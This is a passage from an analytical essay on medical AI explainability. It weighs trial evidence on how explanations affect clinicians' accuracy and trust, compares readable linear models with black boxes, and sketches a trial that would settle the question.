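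Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, the average change is

a × 6.3 − (1 − a) × 4.9

At 73%, the gain is 3.3 points. It falls to zero when a is 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or 44%, so if the two effects stay the same size, the explanations would do more good than harm with any AI that is right more often than that. The average effect was positive, but the result, which Khanna and colleagues call a paradox, is a serious problem for the patients who get wrong advice. The formula weights all mistakes equally, although missing a heart attack is much worse than choosing the second-best cholesterol drug.

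The students also saw the advice in one of two formats, either a single drug or two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 6.6 points in the format with probabilities and 3.1 points in the single-drug format. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, but with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities were more accurate than those who saw a single drug, with or without an explanation. This may be partly because the second drug was sometimes the right one.

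*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a similar trial with 111 novice medical students, also found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. But correct explanations didn't improve it significantly, so the two trials differ on how much correct explanations help. If they have no benefit, no level of AI accuracy can make up for the harm of the misleading ones.

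Students may be easier to persuade than experienced doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They first asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or text written by a language model.

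The text had the largest effects. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 points among laypeople who saw only its verdict and by 13.4 points among those who also read the text. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively. Adding the text to the verdict therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the same calculation as before, the text helps on average only if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. Here the AI was right 83% of the time, so the text still helped the laypeople on average.

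The researchers then gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. The doctors got 11.5% right on their own and about 33% with the AI. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, and MIT reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance".

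That conclusion is too confident. Doctors who are right about only one photograph in nine have few correct answers to lose, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy by much even if they always followed it. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, even though the doctor has been misled. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same photographs is better evidence, because the students relied more on the AI than the doctors did.

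Even this comparison has a weakness, because Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. That includes people who followed the AI's mistakes, but also people who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the disease. Less skilled participants are therefore more likely to count as deferential whether or not they defer, which also weakens the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

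The text explanations didn't make the doctors more accurate than the verdict alone did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the text and 25.8 points with only the verdict, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the text, their confidence matched their accuracy better than when they worked without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist, so this could be valuable even if the first diagnosis is no better.

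The order of steps also mattered. Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but among doctors who got text explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. The measure of deference is imperfect, but the result fits the earlier suggestion from the house-price experiments to ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model.

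When a linear model is wrong, it might be less misleading than a language model's text. Khanna and colleagues point out that a language model can write an equally fluent argument for a right and a wrong answer. The contributions in a linear model can reveal some mistakes. In the invented model of death in hospital, for example, a creatinine mistyped as 12 adds 7.7 to the log-odds, far more than anything else in the patient's record, and a doctor who looks at the list should notice it. Doctors may not look, though, since visible weights made laypeople worse at correcting the model's errors in some of the house-price experiments.

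### Familiarity, validation and stated uncertainty

If readability isn't the main reason clinicians trust a model, familiarity is the best-supported alternative. The Centor score got the highest trust ratings even though its users didn't report understanding it much better than the bar chart. Mayo Clinic Platform's *We Need to Open Up the AI Black Box* mentions the argument that physicians already accept many tools without fully understanding them, such as the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a points score, so anyone could check the sum, but few clinicians know the research behind the points.

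Doctors can use a familiar tool quickly, and they have had time to learn its weaknesses. But familiarity doesn't show that the tool is accurate for their patients. Doctors have used the Centor score for decades, and it still predicts too many infections where strep is rare.

Validation, or testing the model on new patients, is a better reason for trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes the view that clinicians don't need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. This is reasonable, but showing clinicians accuracy figures on a screen doesn't seem to be enough to satisfy them. In the strep experiment, the AI that came with such figures lost the most trust compared with the Centor score, 0.41 points after adjustment. The researchers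 had made up the figures for the mock-up, and the clinicians had no way to check them. Published trials and a guideline recommending the tool might have worked better, and the Centor score has both.

Many clinicians also say they want to know how sure the model is. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each feature contributed. The model's uncertainty got the most "strongly agree" answers, but the differences between these wishes weren't statistically significant. Participants cared significantly less about the mathematical principles behind the model, which weakens the case for recommending a linear model because its formula is simple.

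A logistic regression gives a probability for every patient, but that isn't the same as a statement of the model's own uncertainty. Suppose two patients both have a predicted risk of 20%. The first resembles thousands of patients in the training data, and the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 18% to 22%. The second has an unusual combination of diseases, and the interval runs from 5% to 54%. The doctor should give the second prediction much less weight, and can only do so if the display includes the interval. (Even the interval leaves out some sources of error, such as a model that fits the local patients badly.)

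Showing people a model's uncertainty seems to make them more careful. In the experiment with medical students, those who saw probabilities expected to learn less from the AI and updated their beliefs less than those who saw a single recommendation. This lowered their accuracy when the AI was right and raised it when the AI was wrong. For a doctor, this caution is better than trusting or distrusting the model in general only if the uncertainty is well calibrated, so that the model is wrong more often when its stated uncertainty is higher.

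All three sources of trust are available to black boxes too. A hospital can validate a neural network, display its uncertainty and let doctors get used to it. A linear model has an advantage only if its readability adds something beyond these three, and experiments can't show whether it does when the familiar score and the new AI differ in several other ways.

### The comparison that would settle it

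The cleanest test would give clinicians identical predictions from a model they can read and one they can't. Gomez and colleagues instead compared tools that gave different advice about different patients, and Kovalchuk and colleagues added a second prediction to the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe none of their ten studies as comparing a linear model with a black box. The house-price experiments came close because they showed people the same predictions with or without the weights, but the participants were laypeople and the predictions were about apartments.

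A hospital could run such a trial with a single logistic regression. Half of the doctors would see each patient's risk with the weights and contributions, and the other half would see only the risk, described as the output of an AI model. Both groups would get the same confidence intervals and the same information about the model's performance in earlier tests. If the model was new to everyone, both groups would also be equally familiar with it. Each doctor would record a decision before and after seeing the prediction.

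The trial would need plenty of wrong predictions, because the two groups are most likely to differ on those. Suppose doctors override 10% of wrong predictions when they can't see the weights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% when they can, the researchers would need about 200 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If each doctor saw two wrong predictions, as the laypeople in the skin cancer study did, each group would need somewhat more than 100 doctors, because two answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. Few studies of explanations have been that large.

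The result would also depend on which mistakes the trial included. Seeing each feature's contribution can help a doctor catch a mistyped laboratory value. It is less likely to help when the model lacks an important feature, unless the doctor thinks to check the list for it. It could do harm when a correct weight looks strange, like the negative weight on age in the blood pressure model.

### Whether clinicians should prefer a readable model

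Clinicians have several good reasons to prefer readable models. Experts on cancer treatment interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* said that doctors need explanations because they will sometimes disagree with the algorithm, and mentioned liability when an error harms a patient. One of them expected it to be very difficult to convince a physician with a black box when its prediction went against clinical intuition. A model can help most in those cases, since advice that doctors already agree with doesn't change their decisions. A readable model also allows experts to find faults, such as the negative weight on asthma, before anyone uses it, and this benefit doesn't depend on how clinicians use the model later.

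The opposing argument is that patients care about results. If an opaque model identifies more people who are about to deteriorate, a doctor who rejects it because they can't interpret it lets some of those people come to harm. Two of the cancer experts thought explainability was overrated and impossible to achieve without losing performance. Alex John London's comparison with drugs, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, supports this argument.

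Both sides can be right about different models, because the result depends on how accurate the doctor and the model are together. Suppose a black box is right for 85% of patients and a linear model for 80%, and doctors follow correct advice 95% of the time with either. If they also catch 10% of each model's mistakes, they decide correctly for 82% of patients with the black box and 78% with the linear model. To do as well with the linear model, they would have to catch 31% of its mistakes. If the linear model were right for 84% of patients, catching 15% would be enough.

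Whether clinicians should prefer the readable model therefore depends on the size of the accuracy gap. On many tabular clinical datasets, logistic regression does nearly as well as the alternatives, and being able to find faults before use could easily be worth a small loss of accuracy. In these cases, clinicians are right to prefer the readable model, or at least their preference is defensible. When the gap is large, as it often is for images, the preference needs evidence that doctors catch many more mistakes when they can read the model, which experiments so far don't provide.

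The calculation assumes that accuracy figures from development still hold in the hospital. If an opaque model loses several points there, its advantage over the linear model may disappear, and doctors have no easy way to notice. A linear model can lose accuracy too, and its weights won't reveal the loss because they stay the same. A hospital can check for this by running both models on its own patients for a few months before showing either to doctors. Once a model is in use, the hospital should record how often doctors override it and how often those overrides are right. If doctors override correct predictions as often as wrong ones, they aren't using the model well, even if they say they trust it.
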